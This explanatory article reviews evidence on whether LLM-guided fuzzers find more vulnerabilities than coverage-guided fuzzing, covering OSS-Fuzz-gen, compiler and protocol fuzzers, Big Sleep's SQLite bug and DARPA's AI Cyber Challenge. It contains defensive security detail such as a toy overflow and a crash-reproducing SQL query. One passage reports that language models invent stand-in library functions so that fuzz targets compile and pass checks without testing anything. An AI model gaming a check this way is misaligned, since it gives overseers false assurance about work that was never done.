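# Do LLM-guided fuzzers find more software vulnerabilities than coverage-guided fuzzing?

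## Before 2023: how coverage-guided fuzzing works and how fuzzers are compared

Fuzzing is a method of testing software in which a tool called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs, runs a program on each and watches for failures such as crashes. Many of these failures are caused by ordinary bugs, but some are caused by vulnerabilities, which are bugs with security consequences. Companies and open-source projects run fuzzers continuously to try to find vulnerabilities before attackers do.

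Most widely used fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning they record which parts of the program each input reaches and keep the inputs that reach something new. AFL made the idea popular in the 2010s. Its successor AFL++ also works this way, as does libFuzzer, which comes with the LLVM compiler. Since 2023, researchers have been adding large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, to these fuzzers. Judging whether LLMs help find more vulnerabilities requires knowing what fuzzers can do without them and how to show that one fuzzer is better than another, which is difficult.

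### The loop, on a small parser

Take a C function that reads an invented image format:

```c
int parse(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char name[16];
    if (size < 5) return -1;
    if (memcmp(data, "PIX1", 4) != 0) return -1;
    uint8_t n = data[4];
    if (size - 5 < n) return -1;
    memcpy(name, data + 5, n);   /* overflows if n > 16 */
    return name[0];
}
```

The function rejects any input that does not begin with the four bytes `PIX1`. The fifth byte gives the length of a name, and the function copies that many bytes into a 16-byte buffer. It doesn't check that the length is at most 16, so a 22-byte file whose fifth byte is 17 makes it write past the end of the buffer.

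Before fuzzing starts, the compiler inserts instrumentation, small pieces of code that record which branches a run takes. The fuzzer begins with one or more starting inputs, called seeds, and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an input from the corpus, the set of inputs kept so far.
2. Mutate it by flipping bits, overwriting or deleting bytes, or splicing in part of another input.
3. Run the instrumented program on the result.
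4. If the run reached a branch that no earlier run reached, add the input to the corpus.
5. If the program crashed, save the input and report it.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) presents this loop as pseudocode with replaceable parts, and most fuzzing research replaces one of them.

The first mutated input of five bytes or more passes the size check, so the fuzzer keeps it and builds on it. The next check requires the input to start with `PIX1`. A uniform random guess at four bytes has a 1 in 2^32 chance of being right, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. At 10,000 runs per second, a correct guess takes five days on average, even if every mutation changes only those four bytes. A partial match doesn't help, because an input that starts with `PIX0` takes the same branch as one that starts with `AAAA`, and the fuzzer discards both.

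Fuzzers could solve this problem long before LLMs. The simplest solution is to supply a valid seed file. Another is a dictionary, a list of tokens such as `PIX1` that the fuzzer pastes into inputs. Comparison tracing works without a person supplying the value. REDQUEEN records the values that the program compares, and if the program compares `AAAA` from the input with `PIX1`, it replaces `AAAA` with `PIX1` in the input. The compiler extension laf-intel splits the four-byte comparison into four one-byte comparisons, so that each correct byte opens a new branch. About 1,024 guesses (4 × 256) are then enough on average, if they hit the right positions. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) lists both among the techniques that AFL++ or its sister project LibAFL reimplement. A language model that supplies `PIX1` therefore solves a problem that a well-configured AFL++ can also solve. Tracing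 helps less when the whole input must follow a structure. A JavaScript engine, for example, rejects nearly all random text.

### Targets, sanitizers and OSS-Fuzz

A fuzzer produces bytes, but programs use a library by calling its functions, so somebody has to write a small program that connects the two, called a fuzz target (also a harness or driver). For `parse` the target is one line, but for a real library it may have to create objects, set options and call functions in a valid order. Google describes the manual work as drafting the target, fixing compilation errors, running it briefly to find and fix mistakes in the target itself, then running it for longer and tracing any crashes to their cause.

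A fuzzer cannot find a bug in a function that no target calls, directly or indirectly. A carelessly written target can also hide bugs in code that it does call. *Tips for more effective fuzz testing with AFL++* (2025), a guide that draws on about 1,000 fuzzed projects, gives an example. AFL++ passes the target a memory buffer larger than the input. If the target passes that buffer straight to the library, a read past the end of the input still lands inside the buffer and goes undetected. Copying the input into a buffer of exactly the same size as the input makes the bug detectable.

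A fuzzer also needs an oracle, which is a way to tell that a run has gone wrong. The simplest oracle is a crash, but it misses many bugs. For example, writing one byte past the end of `name` may have no visible effect. Sanitizers are instrumentation that stops the program as soon as an error occurs. AddressSanitizer, the most common one, would stop `parse` when it writes the seventeenth byte.

Sanitizers also miss some bugs. Another flaw in `parse` is that it returns a byte it never wrote when the length is 0. AddressSanitizer does not check for this, so the fuzzer can run the line millions of times without reporting the flaw, even though the coverage report marks the line as covered. AddressSanitizer also misses some accesses outside the valid part of a C++ container, because that memory belongs to the container's spare capacity. If a decoder produces the wrong colours without crashing,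 only an oracle that checks for the right colours can detect the error.

OSS-Fuzz is Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. By 2024 it covered more than 1,200 projects, and late that year Google counted over 11,000 vulnerabilities that the service had reported and helped to fix in eight years. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) reports that maintainers or security researchers usually write the fuzz targets and assemble the seeds and dictionaries. A new bug in an OSS-Fuzz project is therefore one that fuzzers missed despite a great deal of machine time, though they ran only with the targets, configurations and oracles that people had set up.

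### Where a language model can enter

Each part that people or simple rules supply is a place for a model.

| Part | Usual source | What a model could supply for the image parser |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzz target | A maintainer | Code that passes the input to `parse`, or to a function nobody has fuzzed |
| Seeds | Sample files, test cases, an empty file | A valid `PIX1` file |
| Mutation | Random edits, dictionaries, traced comparisons | An edit that raises the length byte and appends enough data to match |
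| Grammar | A person who knows the format | A description from which a generator builds valid files |
| Oracle | Crashes and sanitizers | A check that the parser returns the name's first letter |

An LLM-guided fuzzer uses a model for one or more of the first four but still runs the search itself. Google's work on model-written targets, which it announced in August 2023, is an example.

A bug-finding agent, by contrast, is a language model with tools that reads the source, forms a hypothesis ("the length can exceed 16") and writes an input to test it. It might need to run `parse` only once where a fuzzer needs millions of runs, and it may not use a fuzzer at all. Google's Big Sleep, which found a flaw in the SQLite database engine in 2024, is one such agent. Its successes are evidence about how well models find bugs by reading code, but they provide little evidence about whether a model improves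 a fuzzer.

### What makes a comparison fair

Fuzzers make random choices, so two runs of the same fuzzer can produce very different results. Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 fuzzing papers published between 2012 and 2018 and found a problem in every paper's evaluation. To see whether the problems mattered, they compared AFL with AFLFast, a modified version that had done well in published evaluations, on five programs. They generally ran each configuration at least 30 times for 24 hours each, using more than 50,000 hours of processor time in total.

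The number of runs, the starting files (seeds) and the running time can all affect which fuzzer appears to find more crashes. On `nm`, a program that lists the symbols in a compiled file, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800, but the medians of 30 runs were 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast. Those runs started from an empty file. When both fuzzers started from one small valid file instead, the medians were nearly equal, at 23 and 24. With three sampled seeds, AFLFast led significantly on `nm` after 6 hours, but AFL led significantly after 24.

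On FFmpeg, a video tool, AFL with its coverage feedback switched off found no crashes when it started from an empty seed. When it started from one valid video, it found a median of 5,000, compared with 102 for ordinary AFL. By this measure, a good seed can matter more than the search method, which is relevant when a model writes the seeds.

All these figures are a poor measure of bugs found, though, because they count crashing inputs that AFL treats as unique. AFL counts two crashes as different if they took different routes through the code, but many routes can lead to the same bug. Klees and colleagues applied the later patches for one program, `cxxfilt`, and checked which crashes each patch fixed. Nine patches accounted for all 57,142 "unique" crashes. Grouping crashes by the function calls active at the time was more accurate, but it still overcounted bugs and sometimes merged different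 ones. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that a ranking can flip easily, but much weaker evidence about which of the two fuzzers finds more bugs.

They advised comparing a fuzzer against a sensible baseline with the same seeds and budget, running many trials of at least 24 hours, applying a statistical test, and counting bugs against a known list. Magma, a later benchmark, provides such a list of 138 real bugs that its makers put back into nine programs. Counting known bugs is more complicated when a fuzzer uses a language model, because old bugs and their fixes are public and the model may have been trained on them.

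Researchers followed little of this advice. Schloegel and colleagues randomly sampled 150 of the 289 fuzzing papers that leading conferences published between 2018 and 2023. Of these, 63% used no statistical test, and half did not disclose the seeds. Another 15% applied the usual Mann–Whitney test to five runs or fewer. That test uses only the order of the results, and with very few runs it has almost no power. For example, three runs of each fuzzer can be ordered in 20 ways. If the fuzzers are equally good, all of one fuzzer's runs will still beat all of the other's in 2 of those 20 orders, or 10% of the time, so even that result cannot meet the customary 5% threshold. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs and prefer tests that resample the data.

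Papers usually count new bugs in real software by CVEs, entries in a public register of vulnerabilities. Such a count is weak evidence without a response from the maintainers, though it may look stronger than a benchmark score. Of 339 CVEs that 35 of the papers claimed, developers had fixed or at least acknowledged 43%. Maintainers had ignored 20%, 11% were invalid, and 26% were still confidential, so nobody could check them.

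Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims they tested. They had picked papers that caught their eye, so this result is not an estimate for the whole field. One of the eight was DARWIN, a 2023 fuzzer that chooses mutations with an evolutionary algorithm. When they replaced the algorithm with random choices and left the rest alone, coverage did not change significantly. They therefore could not show that the algorithm was what made DARWIN better than older fuzzers.

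### Coverage as a stand-in for bugs

Bugs are rare and sorting bug reports is slow, so many papers compare coverage instead. Böhme and colleagues tested this practice by running each of ten fuzzers on each of 24 programs 20 times, for 23 hours per run. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports, which software and then two engineers reduced to 235 distinct bugs.

Within a program, coverage and the number of bugs found rose together closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect). But the rankings of the ten fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found agreed only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.5. So a fuzzer tends to find more bugs as its coverage grows, but the fuzzer with the most coverage may not find the most bugs.

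For four years, that result was read as a warning against ranking fuzzers by coverage. In July 2026, *In Bugs We Trust?*, by Madadi, Lee and colleagues, including Böhme, gave another explanation. They split the benchmark programs into random halves and checked whether the ranking on one half predicted the ranking on the other. Coverage rankings agreed well between halves. Bug rankings agreed weakly on the 2022 data and moderately on Magma. On the 2022 data, coverage on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bugs did. Much of the disagreement between coverage and bug rankings may therefore be noise from small numbers of bugs, and a lead of three or four bugs is weak evidence that one fuzzer is better than another.

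This evidence doesn't show how well coverage indicates bug finding when a model writes the fuzz target, because every fuzzer in the 2022 study used the same target and seeds for a given program. A new target reaches different functions, and the additional code it covers may contain many bugs or none.

### Neural fuzzers, a precedent

Researchers had applied machine learning to fuzzing before LLMs, and claimed large gains. *NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) trained a small neural network to predict from an input's bytes which branches the program would take. Because the network approximates the program's abrupt branching with a smooth function, the fuzzer can compute which bytes to change, and in which direction, to reach a new branch. *NEUZZ* reported three times the branch coverage of ten other fuzzers over 24 hours, and 31 new bugs that the others missed.

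Five years later, Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) re-tested fuzzers of this type against AFL and AFL++ in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*. Their improved version, Neuzz++, performed better than the original, but the standard fuzzers almost always beat it. NEUZZ's creators, She, Pei and colleagues (2024), rejected the result in *When Revisiting is Wrong!*, blaming bugs in the re-test, including errors in how it collected training data and fuzzing results. Their rerun covers four programs with five runs each, and compares NEUZZ only with AFL. This casts doubt on the re-test but doesn't show that NEUZZ beats AFL++, the fuzzer a practitioner would use.

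### Three baselines

Suppose an LLM-guided fuzzer finds the overflow in `parse`. What that proves depends on the baseline, the system one measures it against.

The test that DARWIN failed isolates what the model contributed. It involves running the same fuzzer without the model, with the same target, time and starting files, and with comparison tracing on. If AFL++ finds the overflow anyway, the model added nothing except perhaps speed.

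This comparison is uninformative when the model wrote the fuzz target, because a fuzzer finds nothing without a target, so any target that finds a bug looks like an improvement. A better baseline is the same fuzzer with a target written by a person who knows the library. A model that matched that person would still be valuable, since thousands of functions have no target, but it would save labour rather than improve how fuzzers find bugs.

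For a maintainer with a fixed budget, the more practical question is whether another method, such as AFL++ on more machines, a bug-finding agent or a human auditor, would have found more for the same money. The cost has to include processor time, the model's fees and the hours people spend on setup and false alarms. Schloegel and colleagues found four papers that did not count the new fuzzer's preparation time. If a model spends an hour reading the source before fuzzing starts, leaving out that hour gives the LLM-guided fuzzer the same advantage.

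## 2023 onwards: language models write fuzz targets and test inputs

Google's OSS-Fuzz team began by using a language model to write fuzz targets. In August 2023 it announced that new targets for tinyxml2, an XML parser, had raised the share of the parser's lines covered by fuzzing from 38% to 69%. The software that generated the targets became an open-source tool called OSS-Fuzz-gen.

### How OSS-Fuzz-gen works

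The tool first picks functions worth fuzzing, such as those that lead to a lot of code but have little coverage so far. For each function it then automates the developer's four steps:

1. Draft a target. The prompt gives the model the function's definition, the types it uses, code that calls it and any existing unit tests.
2. Repair compilation. If the target does not compile, the model receives the error messages and tries again.
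3. Run the target briefly and fix obvious faults. A target that crashes immediately, for example, is probably at fault itself.
4. Run it for longer and trace each crash to its cause.

In 2023 the model handled only drafting and compilation. By November 2024 it could do all four steps, and Google was working on a fifth, fixing the vulnerability.

The tool's results improved as it became more automated. In January 2024, its targets added coverage in 160 of the 297 projects Google tried. By November, they had added coverage in 272 projects, reaching more than 370,000 previously uncovered lines and exposing 26 new vulnerabilities. Those projects had already had hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing.

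Google's largest coverage improvement in a single project was 7,000%, from 77 covered lines to 5,434, but this mostly reflects how little code the old fuzz targets included. The documentation of Google's *oss-fuzz-gen* shows that the project was oneDNN, a deep-learning library whose old targets compiled in only 210 lines of its code. The new targets compiled in far more.

The documentation also has a later list of 30 "bugs/vulnerabilities". Nineteen are reads outside a buffer, and only one has a CVE number. The list is good evidence that new targets find new bugs, but it doesn't show how many of the bugs an attacker could exploit.

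### The OpenSSL bug

The vulnerability with a CVE number, CVE-2024-9143, is in the encryption library OpenSSL. Google wrote that the flaw was probably about 20 years old and that none of OpenSSL's existing human-written fuzz targets could have found it.

The advisory from OpenSSL (2024) makes Google's claim plausible. OpenSSL reads or writes outside an array when a program passes an invalid polynomial to the low-level functions for one family of elliptic curves. The encoding used in certificates cannot represent such a polynomial, so a target that feeds certificates to OpenSSL could run forever without triggering the flaw. A target that calls the low-level functions directly could trigger it, whether a person or a language model wrote the target. Google's claim compares a new target with old ones, so it doesn't show that a person writing a new target for the same functions would have missed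 the bug.

The bug is also less serious than its location suggests. OpenSSL rated its severity Low because it knew of no protocol that would let an attacker supply the invalid values and thought that vulnerable applications were unlikely to exist. It did not rule out remote code execution, but waited for its next scheduled releases to include the fix.

Google's better argument is that model-written targets save labour. It estimated in 2023 that matching the tinyxml2 result by hand would take at least a day, and that doing the same for every OSS-Fuzz project would take several years. If nobody is going to write those targets, the realistic alternative to a model-written target is having none.

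That argument doesn't apply to cJSON, a JSON parser in which Google found a bug in a function that already had a human-written target. According to Google, running a function's lines does not test every combination of settings and states, so a different target can expose different bugs. A second human-written target might also have exposed the bug, but developers have little reason to write one for a function that already looks covered.

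### Model-written targets against human-written ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective Are They?*, compared fuzz targets written by language models with existing ones. They chose 86 functions from 30 C projects for which OSS-Fuzz already had targets, and asked five models to write new ones. GPT-4 wrote working targets for only 9 functions when they asked it once and gave it just the function's name. It succeeded on 78 (91%) when they added examples of the function in use, returned error messages for repair and allowed up to 40 fresh attempts. Nearly half of those 78 needed more than one attempt.

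Telling good targets from bad ones was harder. A target can compile, run and gain coverage while testing the wrong thing, for example by using the fuzzer's bytes as a file's name instead of its contents. Zhang and colleagues had to write specific checks by hand to catch such mistakes in targets for 29 of the 86 functions.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the model-written and OSS-Fuzz targets five times each, for 24 hours per run, under both AFL++ and libFuzzer. For most functions, the model-written targets matched or beat the OSS-Fuzz targets on coverage and unique crashes. But hand-written checks had already removed the bad targets, and the researchers say false alarms would otherwise have overwhelmed the results.

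The comparison favoured the models in other ways. It included only the 53 functions that both GPT-4 and a smaller open model had solved, and it ran every target without the seeds or dictionary that maintainers normally supply. The models may also have seen the OSS-Fuzz targets in training, though the models' code looked different and often called other functions. The human-written targets had a clear advantage in checking that the library behaved correctly, which the OSS-Fuzz targets did for 15 of the 78 solved functions and the model-written targets did for none.

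Newer models still produce bad targets. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, found that models sometimes invent a function to get past the compiler. For the image parser `parse` in the previous section, such a target might look like this:

```c
/* invented stand-in for the library's function */
int parse(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) { return size > 4; }

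int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzz target built on invented definitions compiles and never crashes, but it doesn't test the library. When DeepSeek V3.2 had little information about the code, 24 of the 61 targets that passed the usual checks contained invented definitions.

Yang and colleagues added a check for this, along with tools that let the model look up definitions and uses in the source. They tested the system on one function from each of 243 OSS-Fuzz projects, using GPT-5 mini and allowing three attempts. It produced a valid target for 88% of the C functions and 81% of the C++ functions, compared with about 55% of each for OSS-Fuzz-gen with the same model. Each success cost about 21 cents. Sherpa, which relies entirely on a coding agent, succeeded less than 25% of the time, partly because the agent often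 reused an existing target.

Yang and colleagues then generated 1,854 targets for 11 libraries and fuzzed each for an hour. They found 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes, which came from mistakes in the targets, such as freeing memory that the library still owned. Eight of the real bugs were heap buffer overflows, and the rest included endless loops and leaks. Developers had already fixed most of the 15 bugs. The study did not include human-written targets, so it shows an improvement over earlier tools but not over targets written by people.

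The same division of labour is now in use outside research papers. CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) describes a prototype from Poland's computer emergency response team. A language model writes targets, repairs them and sorts crashes, while AFL++, libFuzzer and two other fuzzers run the search. In three weeks the prototype tested 50 open-source projects and recorded 696 unique crashes, classing 550 as real and 141 as false. The ratio of real to false crashes is much better than in Yang's study, but here a language model decides which crashes are real.

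Two of the bugs the system found are clearly vulnerabilities. One could let an attacker escape from a VirtualBox virtual machine, and the other lets a single web request hang a server process that uses the ModSecurity firewall. CERT Polska did not run the system without a model, so its results don't show how many of these crashes ordinary fuzzing would have found.

### Models that write test programs

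Some software takes programs as input and immediately rejects most programs that have been randomly edited. Language models trained on large amounts of code are an obvious remedy because they can generate valid programs.

TitanFuzz (Deng, Xia and colleagues, 2023) tests the deep-learning libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch. One model writes short Python programs that call a chosen library function. TitanFuzz then blanks out parts of these programs, uses a second model to fill the gaps, and prioritizes variants that combine more functions. FuzzGPT, from the same group, is based on the theory that unusual code finds unusual bugs, so it shows the model programs that triggered past bugs and prompts it to write new ones in that style.

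TitanFuzz found 65 bugs and reportedly achieved 30% more coverage than earlier fuzzers on TensorFlow and 51% more on PyTorch. FuzzGPT found 76 bugs and reportedly achieved higher coverage than TitanFuzz. Developers had confirmed 49 of these bugs as new, and 11 were high-priority bugs or vulnerabilities. Many of the bugs such fuzzers find are wrong numerical results, which they detect by running the same computation on a CPU and a GPU and comparing the results.

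Fuzz4All extends the idea to other languages. A large model condenses documentation into a prompt, and a smaller, faster model uses that prompt to write test programs. Each new prompt includes an earlier program and an instruction to write a new one, mutate the earlier one or write an equivalent. Fuzz4All reports 98 bugs in compilers and other language tools, 64 of them confirmed as new, and an average coverage gain of 37% over the best existing tool for each target.

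None of the three used AFL++ or libFuzzer as a baseline. Their baselines were specialised tools, which for C and C++ were the program generators Csmith, YARPGen and GrayC. Xie, Xu and colleagues argue in *Kitten* that this comparison was biased. Csmith and GrayC generate only well-defined programs, because their purpose is to catch compilers that mistranslate correct code. Fuzz4All looks for crashes and hangs, so it can give the compiler any input and therefore reaches more of the compiler's code.

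Kitten, the alternative baseline, uses no language model. It parses programs from a compiler's own test suite into trees, then swaps, deletes and repeats branches. In 24 hours it covered 48% more of GCC than Fuzz4All did, 10% more of LLVM and 34% more of the Rust compiler. It found an average of 19.3 bugs per run in GCC, 20.3 in LLVM and 15.7 in the Rust compiler, while Fuzz4All found 5.7, 0.3 and none.

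The test suites probably explain much of the result, since Grammarinator, an older grammar-based fuzzer that started from the same programs, also found more bugs than Fuzz4All in all three compilers. Fuzz4All may also have been at a disadvantage, because Xie and colleagues ran it with its default settings and had to write the Rust adapter themselves. Even so, the result is evidence against the claim that a language model was needed to improve on existing tools.

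*FUNFUZZ* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026) included Kitten as a baseline for C, but not AFL++ or libFuzzer. FunFuzz keeps several separate populations of model-written programs. It favours programs that reach new lines of the compiler and puts them into later prompts. Every three hours, it copies some of the best programs from stronger populations to weaker ones. The table gives the number of distinct compiler crashes each system found in three 24-hour runs.

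| Compiler | Fuzz4All | Kitten | FunFuzz | FunFuzz with Kitten's seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 5 | 9 | 14 | 34 |
| Clang | 14 | 26 | 24 | 52 |

Without seeds, FunFuzz clearly beats Fuzz4All, which uses the same model, but is roughly level with Kitten. It finds five more crashes than Kitten on one compiler and two fewer on the other, which is weak evidence that either is better. The last column is more informative because it is the only one in which FunFuzz and Kitten have the same starting programs. FunFuzz finds two to four times as many crashes there, though Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound and not as a fair comparison.

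This is the best evidence so far that a model can add something to a strong conventional fuzzer for compilers. It is unclear how much the model contributed, because FunFuzz also selects programs by coverage and Kitten does not. Running FunFuzz's search with Kitten's mutations in place of the model would have separated the two effects. FunFuzz also ran its model on a data-centre GPU, while Kitten ran on a laptop.

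These counts also don't measure vulnerabilities. FunFuzz found 119 distinct internal compiler failures across C and C++, 80 of which developers confirmed. An attacker who can choose what source code a developer compiles usually has easier methods of attack than crashing the compiler.

### Network protocols

Messages to a network server must follow a particular order as well as a particular format. AFLNet, a coverage-guided fuzzer descended from AFL, mutates recorded sessions and infers the server's state from its response codes. In 2024, Meng and colleagues added a language model to AFLNet to create ChatAFL.

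ChatAFL prompts the model for a template of each message type in the protocol. For an FTP file server, one template would be `USER <name>`, where the fuzzer may change the name but should keep the command. Models sometimes produce false details, so ChatAFL repeats the prompt and keeps the answers that recur. It also uses the model to add missing message types to the recorded sessions. If coverage stops growing for a set number of messages, ChatAFL gives the model the recent exchange with the server and prompts it for a message that would move the server into a new state.

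In 24-hour runs on six servers, ChatAFL made 48% more transitions between states than AFLNet and reached 30% more states, but it covered only 5.8% more code. The gains differ because a new response code counts as a new state even if the server produces it by running mostly code that earlier inputs had already reached. Code coverage is therefore the better guide to how much more of the server ChatAFL tested. ChatAFL also found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, of which AFLNet found three. These numbers are small, but AFLNet is the right baseline for isolating the model's contribution because ChatAFL is AFLNet with a model added.

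### A model inside AFL++

In *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025), Lu, Ding and colleagues ran the equivalent test on AFL++. Their system sends inputs to a model, which analyses the format and returns an edited version. AFL++ uses these edits when they arrive and its own mutations otherwise. The team tried four open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, in three one-hour trials and three four-hour trials, and measured coverage, not bugs.

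No model consistently beat plain AFL++. On the six programs tested with all four models, the best model for each program was ahead of AFL++ on four after one hour, but on only two after four hours (with three worked examples in the prompt). This comparison favors the models because the best one for each program was picked after the results were known. On the packet-capture library libpcap, the best model reached 35% of branches in four hours and AFL++ reached 40%. On the font library FreeType, the best model reached 40% and AFL++ reached 39%.

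Some of the worst results may come from a fault in the set-up. On SQLite, AFL++ covered 63% of branches in four hours, while the version with Llama 3.3 covered 26.91%. That figure was exactly the same after one hour, and with all three versions of the prompt. A fuzzer that falls back on AFL++'s own mutations should not stall like that, however bad the model's suggestions are. This makes the experiment weaker evidence against model-written mutations than its headline result implies.

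Language models are far too slow to write every mutation. AFL++ can run more than 3,000 inputs per second, while about 35% of the requests to Llama 3.3 in the study by Lu and colleagues timed out. The study used two older workstation GPUs, and faster hardware would help, but not enough to close the gap. It makes more sense to call the model rarely. ChatAFL calls one when coverage stalls, CERT Polska's system has one write structured inputs only in late cycles, and teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used models to write seeds.

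## Late 2024 and 2025: the SQLite bug and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The bug-finding agent Big Sleep found its SQLite flaw by testing its ideas in a debugger. Unlike the systems in the previous section, it did not use a fuzzer. Big Sleep is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. It grew out of Naptime, a framework that Project Zero had tried on benchmark problems earlier in 2024.

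### How Big Sleep found the flaw

Google Project Zero (2024) describes the discovery in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*. The team used variant analysis, in which a researcher starts from a known flaw or a recent change and looks for similar mistakes nearby. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. It then gave the agent the text and description of a change and asked it to look for related problems in the current code.

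In the successful run, the model was Gemini 1.5 Pro and the change affected how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables, whose contents are computed by code. The agent suspected that SQLite was mishandling the conditions in such queries. It tried to adapt a test that came with the change, but the test needed an extension that was missing from the build. It then switched to `generate_series`, a virtual table that produces a list of numbers, and triggered a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for. Its explanation was vague until the program crashed. Afterwards it worked out the exact cause and wrote a one-line query that reproduces the flaw:

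```sql
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

SQLite numbers a table's columns from 0, but it uses −1 for `ROWID`, the built-in row identifier. The function that plans `generate_series` queries did not allow for this. Simplified, it did the following:

```c
int aIdx[7];
int iCol = iColumn - 1;   /* -2 if the query filters on ROWID */
aIdx[iCol] = i;           /* writes before the start of aIdx */
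```

The write corrupts part of a pointer that the function uses moments later, and Project Zero thought an attacker could probably exploit this. SQLite's developers fixed the bug on the day they received the report, before the flaw reached an official release. The risk was also limited because `generate_series` is on by default only in SQLite's command-line shell, not in the library that other programs use, according to Project Zero's bug report as quoted on the forum Hacker News.

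### Could a fuzzer have found it?

Fuzzers missed the SQLite flaw largely because they weren't running the faulty code, so SecurityWeek's headline, *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*, is accurate but easy to misread. The OSS-Fuzz target did not include `generate_series`. Another target, `fuzzershell.c`, contained an older version of the function without the bug. According to a comment in Chromium's copy of that file, someone had pasted the code in from elsewhere in SQLite. There was a configuration for fuzzing the right program with AFL, but few people seem to have used it. Fuzzers had also had little time to find the flaw because it was not yet in a release.

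Project Zero therefore ran AFL itself. It followed SQLite's fuzzing instructions, used the command-line program as the target and checked that the corpus contained the keywords `generate_series` and `rowid`. After 150 CPU-hours, or about six days on one core, AFL had not found the flaw. The team also tried making the task easier, for example by adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary. It concluded that AFL would find the flaw quickly only if it started from a query very close to the one that crashes SQLite.

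Coverage is a poor guide here because, in the simplified code, a filter on an ordinary column and a filter on `ROWID` run the same lines. AFL therefore can't detect when an input is closer to triggering the bug.

Still, this is a weak baseline. Project Zero acknowledged that AFL is poorly suited to SQL, because most random edits produce queries that the parser rejects. It reported one AFL run, whereas Klees and colleagues recommend many. The team thought a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective at finding vulnerabilities. Chromium's *Fuzzing SQLite* lists several such fuzzers, including ones that use a grammar for SQL queries.

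A suitable fuzz target would almost certainly have found the bug. A fuzzer that generates `generate_series` queries with filters on every possible column would hit `ROWID` within seconds. But anyone building that fuzzer today knows which extension and column matter, whereas before the discovery they would have had to pick them out of everything SQLite can do. A fair test would require fixing the fuzzer's design before counting all the bugs that it and the agent find.

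Project Zero also ran its experiment with hindsight, choosing the target and checking the keywords after it knew about the bug. This should have helped AFL, so AFL's failure is reasonably good evidence that ordinary AFL would not have found the bug soon. The team didn't run a grammar-based fuzzer, so the experiment is no evidence about how one would have done.

The evidence on the agent also has a selection problem, because Project Zero described one success without giving the number of changes the agent had reviewed, its false leads or its cost. The SQLite flaw therefore shows that an agent can find a real vulnerability that the existing fuzzing set-up missed, but it provides no success rate to compare with a fuzzer's. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found CVE-2025-6965, a memory-corruption flaw which, according to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation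 of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025), affected every SQLite version before 3.50.2. This flaw had been released to users, so fuzzers had had more time to find it. That answers one of the earlier objections, though it is still unclear whether any of the fuzzers' targets could reach the flaw.

### The AI Cyber Challenge final

Project Zero had picked SQLite because Team Atlanta, a competitor in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, had found a less serious bug in it in 2024. DARPA is the US military's research agency, and teams in its two-year challenge built systems to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The 2025 final is more useful evidence than a single discovery because the organisers had planted the flaws, so they knew how many there were.

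*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. Seven teams' systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on versions of real C and Java projects. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of LLM credit. (DARPA's announcement could mean $50,000 from each of three AI companies, but no team spent more than $29,400 on models.) The organisers provided fuzz targets for every scored challenge, so the final did not test whether models can write them. A team earned up to 2 points for a proof of vulnerability, an input that reproducibly triggers the flaw, and up to 6 for a patch. Points fell by up to half as the deadline approached.

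Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, or 86%, and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the total as 70, which would put the share found at 77%, but corrected its announcement to 63 after the competition's administrator reviewed the count. Zhang, Park and colleagues also list 63.

The teams also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 and the later study counted 25, but many of these exhaust memory or overflow the stack, which usually just crashes the program.

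The teams relied on models to very different degrees. The table lists four teams' points for proofs of vulnerability and their spending on all tasks, including patching.

| Team | How it looked for bugs | C | Java | Total | Models | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many fuzzing and LLM tools combined | 52.6 | 27.0 | 79.6 | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Mainly fuzzing, with model-written seeds | 49.1 | 21.1 | 70.1 | $1,100 | $38,700 |
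| Theori | Mainly LLM agents | 22.7 | 31.6 | 54.3 | $11,500 | $20,300 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | Mainly LLM agents | 22.6 | 29.7 | 52.3 | $12,200 | $63,200 |

42-b3yond-6ug came second on proofs of vulnerability while spending about 2% of its LLM credit. This is weaker evidence for fuzzing than it first appears, because much of the difference between teams comes from their own systems crashing. The organisers released challenges in seven phases. Theori's system stopped after the fourth, and the system built by Trail of Bits, a security company that came second overall, stopped after the third. Many of the C vulnerabilities came later, when those two systems could no longer score.

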